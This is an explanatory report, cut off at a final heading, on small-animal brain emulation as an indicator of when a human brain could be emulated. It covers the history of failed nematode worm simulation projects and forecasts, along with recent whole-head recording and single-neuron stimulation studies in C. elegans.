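# Worm, zebrafish, fly and mouse emulations as indicators of when a human brain could be emulated

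## What a brain emulation is and why small animals are used to judge progress

Whole brain emulation, informally called "uploading", is the proposed copying of a particular brain into a computer. In the usual plan, scientists would preserve the brain, scan it finely enough to see how its cells connect, and use the scan to build a model that behaves as the original did because the same things happen inside it. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out a roadmap for the idea after a workshop in Oxford, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what had happened since.

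Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. It has about 86 billion neurons, and the largest piece that anyone has imaged in enough detail to see the connections between neurons is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. People who want to know when a human emulation might arrive therefore watch smaller nervous systems, mainly those of the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, the larval zebrafish, the adult fruit fly and the mouse. A milestone here is a stated achievement in one of these animals that someone takes as evidence about when a human brain could be emulated. It might be a leading indicator, which is something observable early that changes the probability or expected date of a later event, or it might only add to knowledge of that animal's biology.

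### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets a new machine run software written for an old one by imitating the old machine's processor and memory. Sandberg and Bostrom applied the term to brains. They call a model a simulation if it mimics a system's outward results, and an emulation if it mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce them, at some suitable level of description.

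They also give the distinction a mathematical form. Suppose a system S has an internal state x, which changes from moment to moment by a rule f under inputs I, and a second rule g turns the state into outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model T has a state X, an update rule F and an output rule G. T simulates S if, given the same inputs and a starting state close to that of S, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. T emulates S if F is also the same as S's update rule f when each state of T is paired with exactly one state of S. A simulation may therefore produce the right outputs through a convenient choice of G, while an emulation must also pass through the corresponding internal states.

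Under a strict definition, no model of a brain would count even as a simulation. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that a network of only three neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny error in the starting state grows until the model no longer matches the original. They suggest a looser standard, under which the model's errors must be smaller than the brain's own noise. Brains work despite this noise, so such a model would be practically indistinguishable from one way the original could have behaved. A mismatch in one particular movement is therefore weak evidence that an emulation has failed, and a fair test compares the range of things the model does with the range of things the animal does.

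Zanichelli and colleagues keep the same distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions well. But the diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

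### What an emulation needs

A neuron is a nerve cell with branching fibres that collect signals and carry them onward. It passes signals to other neurons mostly at synapses, junctions where a gap of 20 to 30 nanometres separates two cells and a chemical released by one excites or inhibits the other. Within a neuron, the signal usually travels as a spike, or action potential, which is a brief, all-or-nothing electrical pulse. Some fruit fly sensory neurons fire more than 200 spikes a second under stimulation, while some mouse neurons fire less than once in a thousand seconds. Researchers think that most of the worm's neurons use smoothly graded voltages instead and that only a few spike.

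Two other kinds of signalling are harder to map. Gap junctions are pores that pass current directly from cell to cell, and the usual imaging methods often miss them. Neuromodulation is signalling by substances such as dopamine and neuropeptides, which change how circuits behave. A wiring map does not show this signalling.

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, an emulation requires three capabilities, one of which is recording the activity of neurons in the living animal. For small brains the main method is calcium imaging, in which neurons carry a fluorescent marker whose brightness follows their activity, usually too slowly to show single spikes. Modellers use recordings to fit a model's unknown quantities and to check the model against activity that was not used to fit it. Recording alone yields only correlations, so experimenters also use perturbation, switching a chosen neuron on or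 off, often with light, and measuring what changes.

Another capability is mapping the brain's wiring, which is done after death. Technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, photograph every slice under an electron microscope, and run software that traces each neuron from slice to slice. The software mistakenly splits some neurons and merges others, and people then correct these errors in a step called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of every neuron in a nervous system and the synapses between them.

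The remaining capability is modelling. Programmers represent each neuron with equations and connect the neurons according to the connectome. Neuron models range from a single point that adds up its inputs to a branching structure of many compartments with its own ion channels. Programmers can then test whether the whole model predicts neural activity that they did not use to fit it. They can also give it a simulated or robotic body, so that its outputs change its inputs, which the field calls embodiment.

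Sandberg and Bostrom also named three capabilities in 2008, but theirs were scanning the brain, interpreting the scan, and simulating the result. They did not list recording the living brain separately. It is now one of the three because it has proved so hard to work out how a neuron behaves from a picture of it, a task known as structure-to-function mapping. Without recordings, modellers have to infer everything from structure, which Zanichelli and colleagues say leaves much of the model undetermined.

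All of these definitions contain the phrase "at a chosen level of detail", so someone who chooses a coarse enough level can call almost anything an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues try to prevent this with the term "minimal brain emulation". They rate models on seven dimensions: accuracy of the wiring, share of neurons, cell types, plasticity (the capacity of connections to change), detail of each neuron, neuromodulation, and time resolution. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online summary of their report (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), defines the minimum as a model that includes approximately all the neurons, follows an accurate synapse-level connectome, distinguishes between cell types, uses at least point neurons, and runs at the timescale of spikes.

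That definition is deliberately minimal. A model that meets it is a candidate for being an emulation, and how well it matches the animal is a further, quantitative question. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025), written for lay readers, sets a much stricter standard for what it calls "biologically faithful" emulation. That standard includes neurons with many compartments, non-neuronal cells, connections that grow and disappear, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body. The same fly model could meet the first definition and fall far short of the second, so a headline about an "emulated" animal means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

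### Four animals and a human

| | Neurons | Brain volume | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) | about 2 weeks |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | 0.08 mm³ | larval stage: first 30 days |
| Fruit fly, adult | about 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ | mean of 25 to 85 days in the laboratory |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 420–460 mm³ | 2 to 3 years in the laboratory |
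| Human | about 86 billion | 1.0–1.4 million mm³ | over 70 years on average |

The figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues, except for the human lifespan, which is a rounded world average, and the worm's neuron count, which is the usual 302 instead of their 300.

The number of neurons rises about 460-fold from worm to fly, 500-fold from fly to mouse, and 1,200-fold from mouse to human. On a logarithmic scale, the fly is therefore about a third of the way from the worm to a person, and the mouse about two thirds. These fractions may not measure progress towards a human emulation, because difficulty may not grow by equal amounts each time the number of neurons multiplies by the same factor. For example, microscopes have to scan about twenty times as much tissue per neuron in a mouse brain as in a fly brain. At a resolution of 10 nanometres in every direction, images of a fly brain would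 fill about 80 terabytes, those of a mouse brain about a million terabytes (an exabyte), and those of a human brain 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes.

An animal's lifespan limits how long researchers can observe it and how long it can retain what it learns. In all five species, the longest recordings cover at most a hundredth of a lifetime.

Each animal is useful for different reasons. The worm is cheap, transparent and nearly the same from one individual to the next. The zebrafish larva is also transparent, and it is a vertebrate with spiking neurons. The fruit fly courts, fights, learns and flies, and geneticists have better tools for targeting single cell types in it than in almost any other animal. The mouse is a mammal. These species were chosen partly because laboratories already keep them. In *Model Organisms for Whole-Brain Emulation*, Collins argues for others, including the honeybee,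 which has about a million neurons and learns remarkably well, and the Etruscan shrew, a mammal whose brain is roughly a sixth the size of a mouse's.

### Five steps for judging an animal

To compare achievements as different as a wiring map and a swimming robot, it helps to hold every animal to the same questions. For each of the four, the later sections ask how far researchers have got with:

1. a full connectome;
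2. a recording of activity from over 90% of the neurons;
3. a model that predicts activity or behaviour outside the data its builders fitted it to;
4. a model that runs a body through a broad range of the animal's behaviour;
5. a model that keeps what one individual had learned, and can go on learning.

The ordering is original to this report, but it draws on the success criteria in the 2008 roadmap, the table behind the "minimal brain emulation", and a test that the programmer Jeff Kaufman proposed for worms.

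Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria start with an inventory of the brain's parts and a complete scan, which together make up a "brain database". They considered these important milestones but not emulations. The connectome corresponds roughly to this stage. Next comes a "functional" emulation, which produces basic activity typical of the species, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of the species' behaviour and learning. An "individual" emulation resembles one particular brain more than any other, and an emulation of an animal should be recognisable to someone who knew that animal. The remaining levels are filling a social role, having conscious experience and being the same person, all of which Sandberg and Bostrom set aside as poorly understood.

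The recording step has no counterpart on their ladder. The 90% figure is the threshold at which Zanichelli and colleagues allow the words "whole brain", and when they wrote in September 2025 no recording in any species had reached it with single neurons resolved. (Their online summary raises the threshold to 95%.)

Research on an animal need not complete these steps in order. A team with a connectome can build a model that predicts behaviour before anyone has recorded the whole brain, and a simulated body can walk convincingly under a controller unrelated to the animal's wiring. Prediction and bodily behaviour are both outputs, and a simulation can match outputs without reproducing the brain processes behind them. For example, a statistical model trained on enough recordings could predict well without working like the animal's brain. Each step therefore also requires checking how the model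 gets its results. The most direct check is perturbation. If silencing a given neuron changes the animal's behaviour, silencing the same neuron in the model should change the model's behaviour in the same way. There is no particular reason to expect a model that only matches outputs to pass this test.

In *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*, Kaufman (2014) responded to press reports that an international team had uploaded *C. elegans* into a robot. He pointed out that real worms learn. For example, they can come to associate a certain temperature with food and then seek out that temperature. They do this without growing new neurons or connections, so the strengths of existing connections must be changing. Every worm model of the time held those strengths fixed, and nobody had measured them in an actual worm, so nobody could be said to have uploaded any particular worm.

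Kaufman proposes training two groups of worms to respond to a stimulus in opposite ways, then scanning and simulating both groups. He writes that it would be good progress if the simulated worms responded as their originals did, and that one would also want to see similar learning in the simulation.

A model of the average worm would fail Kaufman's test, because it would respond identically for both groups and so be right about only half the animals. To do better, the scan has to capture something that experience changed in each individual. The training also creates differences between worms, which otherwise have little individuality to recognise. Genetically identical flies differ in whether they tend to turn left or right, and keep the bias for days, and genetically identical mice differ stably in anxiety and sociability. For those animals the familiar-animal check might work without training.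 Passing Kaufman's test would still show only that the scan had preserved one learned habit, which is far less than a lifetime of memories.

### Why an early milestone could bear on a human date

A milestone in emulating a worm or a fly could help predict when a human brain could be emulated, by showing how difficult emulation is or testing which biological details matter. It could also affect that date by attracting more funding.

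The argument from difficulty is the most common one, and it is usually pessimistic. Schons reports the critics' standard complaint that scientists have had the worm's wiring since 1986 and still have no convincing digital worm, so there is little hope for anything bigger. He replies that conditions have changed, with reconstructed insect brains and much richer data now available. They disagree about whether the worm is missing because emulation is hard or because tools and effort were lacking in those years. The falling cost of mapping gives some support to the second explanation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate it at $16,500 per neuron for the original worm connectome and about $100 for recent zebrafish work. But mapping is only one of the three capabilities, and Schons puts the cost for a mouse neuron above $1,000.

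The method used to emulate a small animal also affects how much the result tells us about humans. Suppose a team emulates a zebrafish by recording nearly all of its neurons and fitting a model to the recordings. This would be rather weak evidence about the human case, because the method would not work for large brains. Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-neuron recording of whole mammalian brains to remain extremely challenging for the foreseeable future, because light and electrodes reach only so far into a living brain. Emulating the zebrafish from brain structure alone would be much stronger evidence, because structure can be imaged in a dead brain, which can stay under the microscope for years.

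Sandberg and Bostrom use the term scale separation for cases where a system's large-scale behaviour does not depend on its fine details. For example, one can predict what a computer will calculate from its logic operations without tracking the electric currents underneath. Turbulent fluids lack this separation because small eddies affect large ones. Whole brain emulation assumes that brains have scale separation, so that somewhere between atoms and whole brain regions there is a level below which a modeller may simplify. Sandberg and Bostrom say that emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

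No one yet knows what level of detail an emulation needs, and opinions differ. In an informal poll at the Oxford workshop, most participants put it somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the concentrations of chemicals inside each part of a cell. Two were more optimistic about simpler models, and two thought that details down to protein complexes might be needed, at least at first. Even after simple point neurons had predicted some fruit fly behaviour, Collins doubted that they would be enough and recommended neurons with many compartments. The level needed greatly affects the size of a human project because it determines what a scan must capture and how much computing each neuron takes.

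Researchers can find out which biological details an emulation needs only by studying small animals. In a worm, they can hope to measure everything, build the full model, then remove one detail at a time and see when the behaviour breaks down. Zanichelli and colleagues call this a "detail-first" strategy. They also hope to use the same animals to learn the rules that connect a neuron's structure to its function, and then apply those rules to brains too large to record. On this view, a failed emulation can be as useful as a successful one if the data are good enough for researchers to identify which missing detail caused the failure.

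Funding affects when a human brain could be emulated, not only what people believe about the date. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, or perhaps 5,000 including related work. A few hundred million dollars could transform a field of that size. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that validated emulations of small animals will be important for justifying the much larger sums needed to emulate mammals. Collins thinks an emulated mouse that behaves like a real one might persuade scientists at large that human emulation is worth pursuing.

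This is plausible, but funders have not always waited for milestones. The European Union launched the Human Brain Project in 2013 with roughly €1 billion over a decade. According to Schons, no computational model of a worm existed when the Human Brain Project's forerunner, the Blue Brain Project, began in 2005, and several of Blue Brain's original goals proved harder to reach than expected. A worm emulation that took an enormous grant to produce would be poor evidence that emulation is easy, but it might still convince a government to pay for a mouse emulation.

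## The worm projects that missed their dates

By 1986 John White and his colleagues in Cambridge had spent thirteen years tracing the worm's wiring through electron microscope images, and they had combined five animals into one nearly complete map. The computers of the time could already run 302 simple model neurons. Between the late 1990s and 2011 at least five groups set out to model the whole worm or a large part of it, but by 2021 none of them had a convincing model. Anyone who thought an emulation needed only a wiring map and enough computing power would have expected one within a few years of 1986.

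### Five attempts

The earliest projects had the most ambitious plans. The NemaSys group at the University of Oregon planned to model the worm's body, every neuron, every synapse and all the senses. According to *A History and Pre-History of OpenWorm*, compiled by volunteers on a later project, the group published four papers on parts of the model in 1997 and 1998 but never completed it.

Kitano, Hamahashi and Luke (1998), in *The Perfect C. elegans Project*, argued that it was time to build synthetic models because biologists had worked out the worm's neural circuitry and the full sequence of cell divisions that builds its body, and would soon have its full DNA sequence. They wanted a complete model of the animal's cells and what the cells do, which is much more than a model of its nervous system. Their simulation was incomplete when they published. Kaufman (2011), in *Whole Brain Emulation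 and Nematodes*, looked for later results and found none. The project is weak evidence about how hard emulation is, because it seems to have stopped before anyone learned which problems would block it.

The Virtual C. elegans work at Hiroshima University had a smaller aim and got further. *A Motor Control Model of the Nematode C. elegans* (Suzuki, Goto and colleagues, 2004) combines a model of a neuronal circuit with a model of the moving body to study how the worm controls its locomotion. *A Dynamic Body Model of the Nematode C. elegans* (Suzuki, Tsuji and Ohtake) focuses on gentle touch. The virtual worm backed away when poked on the head, as a real worm does.

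The Hiroshima group had a wiring map but not the strengths of the connections, because nobody had measured them. They found usable values with a genetic algorithm, a search procedure that tries many sets of numbers, keeps those that produce the most worm-like behaviour, and varies them. Kaufman called this step "kind of cheating", which is a fair criticism if the model is judged as an emulation. Once someone has adjusted the numbers until the model backs away from a poke, that behaviour is not evidence that the model works like a worm, and quite different sets of numbers might pass the same test. But the group set out to analyse motor control, not to copy a nervous system, and they did roughly what they planned. Two of them were still modelling single behaviours in 2018, when Soh, Sakamoto and colleagues published a model of how the worm follows chemical gradients.

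OpenWorm began on 1 January 2010, when the software engineer Giovanni Idili wrote on Twitter that his New Year's resolution was to simulate the worm's whole brain. A year later he founded the project with another engineer, Matteo Cantarelli, and Stephen Larson, a neuroscience graduate student in San Diego. They promised to simulate the whole animal and to make all the code and data open to anyone.

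Larson described the plan in the comments under *Looking at Progress on C. elegans*, a survey that Kaufman posted on the forum LessWrong in 2011. The team had already published a structural model of all 302 neurons. They planned to add the connections, then whatever they could find out about each neuron's electrical properties. They would then attach the neurons to a soft simulated body, which Andrey Palyanov was developing in Russia, and use its movements to check whether the neurons were behaving sensibly.

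The OpenWorm team put out five releases between September 2011 and January 2014 and raised $121,000 on Kickstarter in May 2014. The structure in their model came from real (dead) worms, but most of the electrical measurements it needed did not exist. For example, some newspapers took a robot for an uploaded worm, but as far as Kaufman could tell, Timothy Busbice, another of OpenWorm's founders, had set every connection strength in it to either +1 or −1, and it was unclear how he had chosen the value for each connection.

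In a 2015 interview with CNN, Larson said that OpenWorm was "only 20 to 30 percent of the way towards where we need to get". The project had taken four years to get that far, and at the same pace it would have finished between 2024 and 2031. But *No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* (niconiconi, 2021), a pseudonymous follow-up to Kaufman's survey, found no significant advance since the interview. A worm-simulation researcher writing in the magazine Asterisk in 2025 reached the same conclusion and attributed the lack of progress to a lack of data.

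David Dalrymple (davidad) started Nemaload at MIT in September 2011 to get that data. He wanted to engineer worms' neurons so that light could control them, a technique called optogenetics, and so that they would light up when active. An automated machine would stimulate single neurons thousands of times, record how the rest of the network responded, and use a statistical model to choose which neuron to try next. If this had worked, measurements would have replaced the guesses in all the earlier models. He never built the machine. The project ended in October 2013 according to OpenWorm's history, but he left it in 2012 according to niconiconi and Asterisk.

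### The forecasts

Several people put dates or probabilities on the worm in public, most of them in the comments under Kaufman's survey.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple | He would be finished with the worm in 2–3 years, and "Extremely Suprised" if the problem were still open in 2020 | Still open in 2020 |
| Dalrymple | 76% that a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system would exist on 8 June 2014 | None existed |
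| Dalrymple | 99.8% that one would exist on 1 January 2020 | None existed |
| Another commenter | 90% that there would be no whole brain emulation of the worm by 2015 | Correct |
| Kaufman, 2011 | Probably a worm simulation in about ten years | "Nowhere near on track", he wrote in 2021 |

Dalrymple gave his two percentages when Gwern, a regular on the forum, asked for something to register on PredictionBook, a website for recording forecasts. Someone who is 99.8% sure should expect to be wrong once in 500 such forecasts. Dalrymple split the remaining 0.2% between an event that disrupted neuroscience or civilisation as a whole (0.04%) and the worm being so hard that it took eight years (0.16%).

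Another commenter objected that this looked like the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Dalrymple agreed, and added that knowing about the fallacy does not make it go away. The commenter's remedy was to subtract 10 to 15 percentage points from forecasts about technology. That would still have left Dalrymple at 85 to 90% for 2020, so a routine correction for optimism would not have fixed his forecast.

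The commenter who put 90% on the opposite outcome argued from the usual course of a PhD rather than from neuroscience. They reasoned that students are wildly optimistic in their first year or two, and that Dalrymple would probably graduate after five or six years with something far from his original goal.

Nobody agreed in advance what "complete" or "functional" meant. Gwern worried about edge cases, such as a simulation that seemed complete except for one missing wave pattern. Dalrymple replied that writing objective judging rules usually takes months, and that for his own purposes he could go by whether the result felt satisfying. The vagueness did no harm in the end because nothing came close. A later comment in the same thread reports that both forecasts were marked wrong. (niconiconi says that nobody recorded them, but the thread links to both entries.)

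Kaufman, who took the worm's slowness as a reason to expect human emulation later, was far less confident than Dalrymple and still too early.

### Why the wiring was not enough

Dalrymple compared a connectome to a circuit diagram from which someone has erased all the component symbols and left only the wires. The simple neuron model that Kaufman uses to explain the problem shows what is missing. In that model, neuron i fires when

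Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ > θᵢ

Here xⱼ is the activity of neuron j, wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from j to i (negative if it inhibits), and θᵢ is the threshold of neuron i. A wiring map shows which of the w's are not zero, but not their sizes, their signs, or the thresholds. Even if only the signs were unknown, a circuit of ten connections could be any of 1,024 different circuits. For example, biologists knew how the ten neurons that set the direction of crawling connect to each other, but not which of them excite their targets and which inhibit them.

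Most worm neurons seem to use graded voltages, so a firing threshold may be the wrong way to describe them. Asterisk adds that modellers also need the capacitance of each cell's membrane (how much charge it stores) and the shape of the cell's branches.

People in the field disagreed about whether to start modelling anyway. Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist who works on brain scanning, told Kaufman that David Hall, one of the chief scientists behind the connectome data, advised against spending time on simulations because so little was known about how the worm's neurons and synapses behaved. Hayworth thought a well-studied piece of mammalian brain, such as the retina, might be easier. Larson replied that no part of a mammal's brain was documented in anything like the same detail. He also argued that a simulation could use placeholders for missing values until someone measured them, and would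 show biologists which measurements to make. Ten years later, most of the placeholders remained. Larson was probably right that a model helps to organise the gaps in knowledge, but OpenWorm had no means of filling them, and few laboratories were measuring what it needed.

One reason is that the values were very hard to measure in a living worm. Electron microscopes need dead, sliced tissue. For decades the only way to measure a neuron's electrical properties was patch clamping, in which an experimenter places an electrode on each cell by hand. According to Asterisk, this is feasible for about three neurons at once, or 1% of the worm's nervous system.

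Recording with light was the obvious alternative, but the tools became available late. The much brighter GCaMP6 calcium markers came out between 2013 and 2015, around the same time as microscopes that could follow fast activity through a volume of living tissue. OpenWorm's history lists an MIT technique for viewing all the worm's neurons at once under 18 May 2014, three weeks before Dalrymple's first deadline.

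Imaging the neurons would not have been enough either, because recordings alone show only correlations. In 2021 Dalrymple reported serious progress in imaging, much of it in Chinese laboratories, but he could not find any publication that combined imaging of the whole nervous system with controlled stimulation of individual cells. Large-scale measurements of that kind came later.

The worm's body makes all of this harder. It is transparent, which helps, but it is also cylindrical, so it acts as a lens and distorts the image. Its neurons sit close together in three dimensions, with little symmetry to help tell them apart. When the worm crawls, it bends, so the neurons shift and crowd between one image and the next, and software has to work out which glowing spot is which cell. Many experimenters avoid this by holding the worm still in a tiny channel, but Dalrymple pointed out that doing so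 disturbs the worm's overall state. That matters little for studying one circuit, but it defeats the purpose of modeling everything the animal does.

Worms learn, so even perfect measurements would describe only one worm at one time. Connection strengths change, thresholds probably do too, and nobody knew the rules for these changes.

### Money and careers

The people involved put much of the blame on funding. Dalrymple wrote in 2021 that Nemaload needed about $1 million. He got about $10,000 from Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, and then about $100,000 from the investor Peter Thiel, who later lost interest. Larson complained in 2011 that methods for finding out whether a synapse is excitatory or inhibitory already existed, but that government agencies had very little interest in paying anyone to apply them to the worm. OpenWorm's Kickstarter money and Nemaload's grants together came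 to a few hundred thousand dollars, compared with roughly €1 billion for the Human Brain Project.

Very few people were working on the problem. Dalrymple admitted that he had been overconfident about how easy Nemaload would be, and even more overconfident that others would carry on with it. He recalled that from 2014 to 2017, an undergraduate on a summer internship at Ed Boyden's MIT laboratory had looked into it for a month once or twice. He guessed that this was 3–8% of all the work in the world towards a machine for uploading worms. If so, the total over those four years was between one and six person-years. His percentage is only an impression, but even if it is several times too high, the total effort was very small.

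Dalrymple's explanation of why no academic took over Nemaload is the most useful part of his account, because it doesn't assume anyone was foolish. He says ambitious scientists want a project that advances their own specialism, but Nemaload needed advances in at least six: worm genetics, optics, computer vision, worm anatomy, mathematical modelling and automated experimental design.

Researchers also want a result that other scientists will find meaningful. A successful worm upload would have shown that neural dynamics encode learned behaviour, which nearly everyone already believes. Partial success would have been even less meaningful. A recording of half the neurons might reveal whether the worm is looking for food, but researchers can already see that by watching the worm. And biologists with a question about a particular circuit can answer it more cheaply by making only the relevant neurons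 glow.

Finally, the project had no obvious medical use. The worm is not the preferred animal for studying any human neurological disorder, and much of the technology would not transfer to an animal with a skull. Dalrymple concluded that a supervisor had a duty to steer a student towards something else.

People whose projects failed have an obvious reason to blame the funders. More money probably would not have made the June 2014 forecast come true, since the better calcium markers and microscopes were only just appearing. The 2020 forecast is harder to judge. Most of the separate tools existed by 2015, but hardly anyone tried to combine them. There was no well-funded team, so it is unknown whether one would have succeeded by 2020.

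### What existed in 2021

Researchers had completed one of the five steps, the connectome, although the original map combined data from several animals. Nobody had recorded more than 90% of the neurons at single-neuron resolution.

No model of the whole worm had predicted much beyond what its builders had fitted it to. The closest to an exception may be a model from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which a commenter on niconiconi's review described in 2021. The modellers had no measurements of synapse strength, so they set the strength of each connection from its number of synapses, and the simulated worm still reversed when it bumped into a wall. That is more impressive than a fitted response to a poke, but it is a single, simple reflex, and the model used spiking neurons, while most worm neurons probably don't spike.

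Simulated bodies had improved. Most early ones had equal friction at every point, so they could not have crawled as a worm does, and models from 2009 and 2010 corrected this. But no one had a nervous system model that could drive such a body through a broad range of the animal's behaviour, and no one had preserved anything an individual worm had learned.

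## What can now be measured and modelled in the worm

In 2021 Dalrymple could find no publication that combined imaging of the worm's whole nervous system with controlled stimulation of single neurons. By the end of 2023 a group at Princeton had done this for the worm's head, which contains 188 of its 302 neurons, and a group at MIT had recorded most of the head neurons in freely crawling worms. These data give modellers some of what the wiring map leaves out. But the Princeton results suggest that adding the strength and sign of each connection would not turn the map into a working model.

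### Recording a crawling worm

*Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans* (Atanas, Kim and colleagues, 2023), from the MIT group, dealt with much of the tracking problem that had held back earlier recordings. The team engineered worms to carry two fluorescent markers in the nucleus of every neuron, one that brightens with calcium and one that stays steady. While a worm crawls, image-recognition software finds its head and moves the microscope stage to keep it centred. Afterwards, other software uses the steady marker to locate the neurons in every image and work out which spot is which cell. In a control strain built to expose mix-ups, the software followed the right cell in 99.7% of images.

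The group filmed 14 worms for 16 minutes each as they explored sparse food, and recorded 143 neurons per worm on average, about three quarters of the head neurons and just under half of the nervous system. They then recorded 40 worms that also carried NeuroPAL, a set of coloured labels that lets researchers identify a neuron from its colour and position. These 40 worms covered 78 of the 80 classes of head neuron. Because the calcium marker was in the nucleus, the recordings missed signals that stay within a neuron's branches. The worms also did not lay eggs or defecate under the microscope, so the recordings don't cover those behaviours.

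For each neuron, the researchers fitted an equation that predicts its activity from the worm's speed, head bend and feeding rate. About 59% of the neurons tracked at least one of these behaviours. The figure fell to 2.7% when the researchers paired neurons with the behaviour of a different worm, so the relationships are probably real. Some neurons tracked the worm's current behaviour, while others averaged its speed over tens of seconds. The researchers could use the neurons' activity to work out how fast the worm had been moving up to 20 seconds earlier, but not to predict its future speed.

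A neuron's activity may track speed because the neuron drives the movement or because it receives signals about the movement from other cells, and a recording alone cannot show which. The group tested a few cases directly. For example, silencing five types of neuron that tracked speed changed the worms' speed.

Many neurons do not keep the same role, which complicates modelling more than any other finding here. About 31% of the neurons that tracked behaviour changed how they did so during a single recording (24% in the worms with coloured labels). When the researchers heated the area around a worm's head for one second, 35% changed at around that time, and the worm fed less and reversed more for minutes afterwards. A model that gives each neuron one fixed relationship to behaviour will therefore be wrong about a quarter to a third of these neurons within minutes. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical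 Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* (August 2025) is an attempt to model such changes by letting the interactions between neurons vary with context.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how other neurons in the worm's head respond when one is activated. Their worms carried a light-sensitive protein and a calcium marker in every neuron. A laser focused to the size of a single cell activated one neuron for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds while a microscope recorded the others. They activated a neuron every 30 seconds, mostly in random order. A 40-minute session therefore allowed at most 80 stimulations, so they had to combine results from 113 worms.

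The measurements cover 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head. Each pair has a direction, so A's effect on B and B's effect on A count separately. Only 1,310 of the measured pairs, or 6%, passed a strict statistical test for being "functionally connected". This is a lower bound, because many other pairs responded, but not reliably enough to pass. Of the connections that passed, 11% were inhibitory. This is probably an underestimate, because a neuron that is already quiet cannot visibly become quieter.

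The group built a model from the connectome to compare these results with the wiring. They took connection strengths from the connectome data, inferred from gene expression whether each connection excites or inhibits, and made common assumptions about timing. They then stimulated each model neuron in turn. This comparison is fairer than checking for a synapse between two cells, because a measured response may have passed through several neurons on the way.

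Pairs for which the model predicted large responses did tend to respond more strongly. Across all pairs, however, the R² between predicted and measured responses was below zero, where 1 would be a perfect match. This means the wiring-based predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response every time.

The researchers then chose the connection strengths and signs that best matched the measurements, without adding any connection missing from the wiring diagram. The fit improved but remained poor. The earlier worm projects lacked these strengths and signs, but at least in this simplified model, even the best possible values would not have been enough for a good prediction.

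Signalling outside synapses is part of the explanation. Neurons release neuropeptides and other neuromodulators from packets called dense-core vesicles, and these substances diffuse to other cells. The group repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms in which this release is defective. The mutants had a smaller proportion of functional connections, and their responses matched the wiring better.

The neuron RID shows the effect most clearly. It has few and weak outgoing synapses, and the wiring-based model predicted that three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, would not respond to it at all. All three responded strongly in normal worms but weakly or not at all in the mutants. These neurons carry receptors for neuropeptides that RID produces. Some of the responses took less than a second, although neuropeptides are usually thought to change a circuit's excitability slowly.

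Signalling outside synapses is one cause of the mismatch between wiring and responses, but nobody has shown that it is the main one. The group searched for pairs of neurons that communicate purely outside synapses and found 53 candidates, or 4% of the functional connections. That number is a lower bound, but even in the mutants the wiring predicted the responses poorly. Wrong assumptions about timing, changes in synapses with experience, and differences between worms could also contribute.

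The researchers also held the worms still, and the genetic changes made them sluggish. When free, they crawled at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms.

Randi and colleagues' measurements were still better than synapse counts or the wiring-based model at predicting which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms. However, the best result came from driving only six neurons in the simulation, and the group had picked those six because they gave the best match.

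The wiring may also be more informative than this comparison suggests. *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, published in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter in August 2025, covers two preprints according to which the wiring map looks little like the map of measured responses but can still predict neural activity. The mismatch between the maps is not surprising, since signals often travel through more than one connection. The predictive success is harder to reconcile with Randi and colleagues' result, because their model did include indirect routes. How well wiring predicts activity probably depends heavily on what else the model includes.

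Models of the worm could also include a map of its neuropeptide signals. *First wireless map of worm's nervous system revealed*, from UKRI, the British government's research funding body, describes one produced by William Schafer, Lidia Ripoll-Sánchez and their collaborators. The structure of this network suggests that it may process information differently from the synaptic one. Like a connectome, though, the map mainly shows which neurons could signal to which, and a modeller would still need to know how strongly and how fast.

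### Differences between worms

All of these experiments combine data from many worms, assuming that a neuron such as RID does the same job in each. This is largely a good assumption, because the worm's cells divide in the same pattern in every individual and every neuron has a name. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the wiring so similar between worms that further connectomes may add little.

But the wiring differs between individual worms. Randi and colleagues checked their results against four individual connectomes. The shortest wired routes from RID to the cells that responded to it all relied on a single-contact synapse found in only one of the four. Between the neurons AVDR and AVDL, three of the connectomes had no connection and the fourth had a very weak one. Measured responses also varied. The same stimulation could produce a response in one trial and none in the next, and for some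 pairs the response changed sign.

Atanas and colleagues found that some types of neuron tracked different behaviours in different worms, while others tracked the same behaviours in every worm. The variable types overlapped substantially with those that changed role within a single recording, so some apparent differences between individuals may be differences in the state each worm was in at the time.

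Differences between individual worms affect what researchers can build from pooled data. If neuron A excites neuron B in half of all worms and inhibits it equally strongly in the other half, the average effect is zero, which is true of none of them. A model built from averages might still behave like a typical worm, but it might also behave unlike any real worm. To copy a particular worm, researchers would need to know which of its connections are unusual.

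### A detailed model with one behaviour

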